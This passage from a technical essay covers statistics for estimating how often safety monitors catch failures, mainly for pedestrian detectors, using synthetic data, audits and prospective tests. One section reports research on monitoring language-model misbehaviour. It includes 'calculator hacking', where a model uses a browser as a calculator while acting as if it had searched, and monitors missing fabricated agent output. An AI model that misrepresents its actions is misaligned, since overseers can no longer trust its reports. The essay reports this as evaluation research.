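This estimate is right on average even when the synthetic failures are poor imitations, but only if both samples represent the same population. The 5,000 synthetic failures would have to show the same mix of scenes, distances and clothing as natural failures in darkness. An ordinary corruption suite doesn't meet this condition.

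#### When the synthetic sample adds precision

An estimate can be right on average and still be imprecise. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give its variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{DC}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n}$$

The estimate from the 50 natural failures alone has a 95% margin of error of 12.7 points. Adding the synthetic sample increases the margin to about 13.6 points, because the monitor's result on a synthetic version only weakly predicts its result on the natural one (the correlation is 0.22).

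*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by giving the synthetic data an adjustable weight λ:

$$\widehat{DC}_\lambda = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{\tilde f} - \bar f)$$

The bars denote averages. With λ = 0, only the natural failures count, and λ = 1 gives the original estimate. At the best weight, the variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

where ρ is the correlation between matched results. In the example, the best weight is about one third, the estimate is 70.7% and the margin is 12.4 points. The 5,000 synthetic failures improve precision about as much as two or three more natural ones would.

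Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a very large synthetic sample reduces the number of natural cases needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the monitor's results on natural failures and on their synthetic versions. Here the gap between the two detection rates, 90% and 70%, limits ρ. Even if the monitor had detected the synthetic version of every natural failure it caught, ρ would be at most 0.51, so about a quarter fewer natural cases would be needed.

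Researchers evaluating AI models have achieved larger savings. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that adding a language model's output to human annotations could be as good as having over 50% more annotations, while synthetic data alone gave badly biased results. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library for such evaluations and describes a version of the method that weights each group of cases separately. For a monitor, this version would give synthetic fog more weight than synthetic darkness if the fog matched natural results better. It wouldn't help with clear images, for which the developers have no synthetic failures.

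In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on a robot arm that picks up objects. They compared the robot's scores on 60 real objects with its scores on simulated copies, and added hundreds of simulations of other objects. When the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. At 0.59 the reduction was over 20%, and at −0.05 there was none. The other objects came from a public repository, not the collection that supplied the real ones, so the assumption that both sets came from the same population held only approximately.

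Badithela and colleagues also averaged scores over several attempts per object, and warn that single pairs of attempts would probably correlate poorly. A monitor's result on one failure is a single yes or no, so the savings will probably be smaller. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) raise the correlation by training a function to predict the real result from the simulated result and features of the scene. However, matched pairs used to train the function can't also be used for the estimate.

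*PPI++* claims that tuning the weight is essentially never worse than using the real data alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be worse for small samples, because the same few natural cases determine both the weight and the estimate. For normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n−2), which is 0.14 for 50 cases and 0.24 for 20. The paper also finds that the usual confidence intervals tend to be too narrow unless researchers use separate cases to set the weight and to make the estimate.

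### Which failures get recorded

All these methods need natural failures that represent the ones in service, but recorded failures are only those that a person or a system noticed. If the monitor helped find them, its coverage will look too high. Suppose a detector misses 100 pedestrians. The monitor raises an alarm for 60 of them, and the car records all 60. Drivers notice and report ten of the other 40. The log then contains 70 failures, of which the monitor caught 86%, although its coverage is 60%.

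Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if the test result is above a threshold, so they learn little about the cancers the test missed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that checking only positive results makes a test's sensitivity, the medical equivalent of a detection rate, look too high.

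The most direct remedy is a random audit, in which people check a random sample of the recordings that raised no alarm. Suppose the 40 silent misses are among a million such recordings and people check 50,000. They would find two misses on average, each representing 20 in the full set. But they could easily find one, which would give a coverage estimate of 75%, or four, which would give 43%. They would also have a 13% chance of finding none. The developers could then be 95% confident only that there were at most about 60 silent misses, so coverage could be as low as 50%. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to its language models. A behaviour has to occur in about 0.003% of cases to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

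Other methods find more failures per hour of work, but each misses some kinds.

| Method | How it finds a missed pedestrian | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | People check recordings chosen at random | Most rare failures, and pedestrians who are invisible in the recording |
| Second sensor | Software compares the camera's results with lidar or radar | Pedestrians that both sensors miss |
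| Later labelling | Software works backwards from later frames in which the pedestrian is easier to see | Pedestrians who never become clearly visible |
| Drone or roadside camera | Developers compare the car's results with an outside view | Failures in other places or in weather that defeats the outside camera |
| Outside reports | Road users, police or accident investigators report an incident | Failures that nobody saw or that had no obvious consequences |

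*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) argues that checking for missed objects requires a redundant sensor source. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites work that uses drones to provide reference data. Running a second neural network on the same recordings is cheaper but provides a less independent check. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that redundant networks make correlated errors and perform far worse together than independent ones would.

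Developers can use the overlap between two methods of finding failures to estimate how many failures neither method found. Suppose a lidar comparison finds 40 pedestrians that a detector missed, and later labelling finds 30, including 20 of the same ones. The lidar comparison found two-thirds of the cases that labelling found. If the methods are independent, it also found about two-thirds of all cases, so the total is about 60, and neither method found about 10 of them. If both methods tend to find the same easy cases, the total is higher.

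Outside reports can reveal failures that persist after a developer believes it has fixed them. In November 2026, the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into Waymo after its driverless taxis passed stopped school buses. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated the software in all affected vehicles. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta reported six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. That is some evidence of improvement, but a violation leads to a citation only if a person or camera records it.

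### When old failures stop being representative

Developers usually train the next version of a network on the failures they have collected. Suppose the new network still fails on 20 of 100 recorded cases. The monitor's detection rate on those 20 doesn't measure how often it catches new failures, where the new network misses a pedestrian the old one detected, because the collection contains only the old network's failures. To find these new failures, developers have to run the new network on recordings chosen without regard to the old one's errors.

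A network can fail differently in a new operating area even if the network stays the same. Kläs and colleagues mention a car crossing from Germany into France, new sign designs and new kinds of road user. They let the estimated probability of meeting conditions outside the tested scope rise over time.

Usage can also shift without any such change. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models in ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

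### Testing a prediction in service

A prospective test checks all the assumptions together. Before release, the developers write down the coverage they predict from synthetic failures, the versions of the network and monitor, the alarm threshold, the operating area and the method for finding failures. They then put the monitor into service or run it silently, recording alarms without acting on them, and compare its coverage with the prediction.

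Such a test can expose a large error with few failures. Suppose the developers predict 90% coverage and agree to reject that figure if the monitor misses at least five of the first 20 natural failures. They will wrongly reject the prediction about 4% of the time if coverage is 90%, and correctly reject it about 95% of the time if coverage is 60%. The test is much weaker at confirming 90%, because even if the monitor detects all 20 failures, the lower bound on coverage is only 86%.

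No published study appears to have made this comparison for a monitor of a perception network. The closest large test is by Williams and colleagues, who predicted failure rates rather than a monitor's coverage. They took the beginnings of real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model, GPT-5.4, write the next reply. An automatic grader then counted misbehaviour. They fixed their predictions before looking at the corresponding post-release rates, but the predictions included a technical update made after GPT-5.4 came out.

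Across several releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of cases where the frequency of a kind of disallowed content had changed by at least half. The figure for a set of deliberately difficult prompts was 54%. This is good evidence for sampling from real use rather than selecting hard cases. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

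Williams and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in conversations from its own period of use, to separate the effect of the older conversations from the effect of the artificial set-up. The largest errors came mainly from the set-up. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. In the earlier calculation's terms, the mix of cases was roughly right but the resemblance was poor. The same grader measured the predicted and actual rates, so the comparison couldn't reveal misbehaviour that the grader always misses.

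Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, did prospectively test a monitor that looks for made-up content in a language-model agent's output, though on a much smaller scale. Before deployment, the monitor caught all six known failures and none of four new kinds. The six are weak evidence of coverage because Wu had designed the detection rules from similar past incidents. The monitor then ran silently for 26 days and in normal operation for 12, without raising an alarm. Wu had committed in advance to reporting the share of correct alarms as undefined if there were no alarms, which prevented a quiet period from looking like a success. Wu also found that 16 of 24 past incidents had left nothing in the output for such a monitor to detect.

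*Outcome Monitors* (2026) tests a monitor on faults copied from real incidents by people who didn't know which rules the monitor could express. It caught about 46% of them, including 25 of 30 that broke a rule about structured data but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text. It also flagged 0.8% of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools. Nobody checked all the flags or counted the failures it missed, so its detection rate on this real traffic is unknown.

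### Stating the uncertainty in a safety argument

Kläs and colleagues show how a safety argument can include what developers don't know. In their stop-sign example, the target is to miss at most 0.2% of signs without a warning. They assume that the detector always fails outside its tested scope, which they put at 0.05% of uses. Without a monitor, the permitted failure rate within the scope is therefore 0.15%. If the monitor catches at least 30% of the misses, the permitted rate rises to 0.21%. If one test label in 1,000 may also be wrong, it falls to 0.11%.

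They quantify the benefit of a position check that warns when the car leaves Germany, since developers can estimate how often that happens and how reliably the check works. They don't do this for general detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope.

A coverage claim should include the number of natural failures it is based on, how the developers found them, the versions and area it applies to, and the largest plausible share of untested failures. The claim can also be limited in time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that certifying an aircraft type initially requires only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from that period then supports a claim about the next six months and a larger fleet. For a monitor, this works only if somebody keeps looking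 for silent failures, because a log with no failures could also mean that nobody noticed them.

#### Synthetic results as an upper bound

Some developers may prefer to use a synthetic detection rate as an upper bound on the rate for natural failures, because they choose the synthetic failures, can tune the monitor on them and often make them conspicuous. A monitor that catches only 70% of such failures is unlikely to catch 90% of natural ones. Most of the street-scene detectors that Blum and colleagues tested scored better on pasted objects than on real debris.

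But some detectors do better on natural failures than on artificial ones. Dirichlet DeepLab did better on the real debris, and five of the eight translation-error detectors did better on natural omissions than on induced ones. A search that stops just short of an alarm threshold also produces failures that are unusually hard to detect. If a supposed upper bound is too low, the monitor is better than the developers think. This is harmless when they are assessing a single monitor, but when they are choosing between two, they may reject the better one.

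Matched cases can support an upper bound for one class of failure. In the darkness example, the difference of 20 points is larger than its margin of 14, so the developers have good reason to think the synthetic rate is too high for darkness. An upper bound on total coverage also has to allow for the possibility that the monitor catches all of the untested clear images. Using the synthetic rates for the tested half of failures and 100% for the other half gives a bound of 96.3%, which is higher than the 95.5% the developers first measured.
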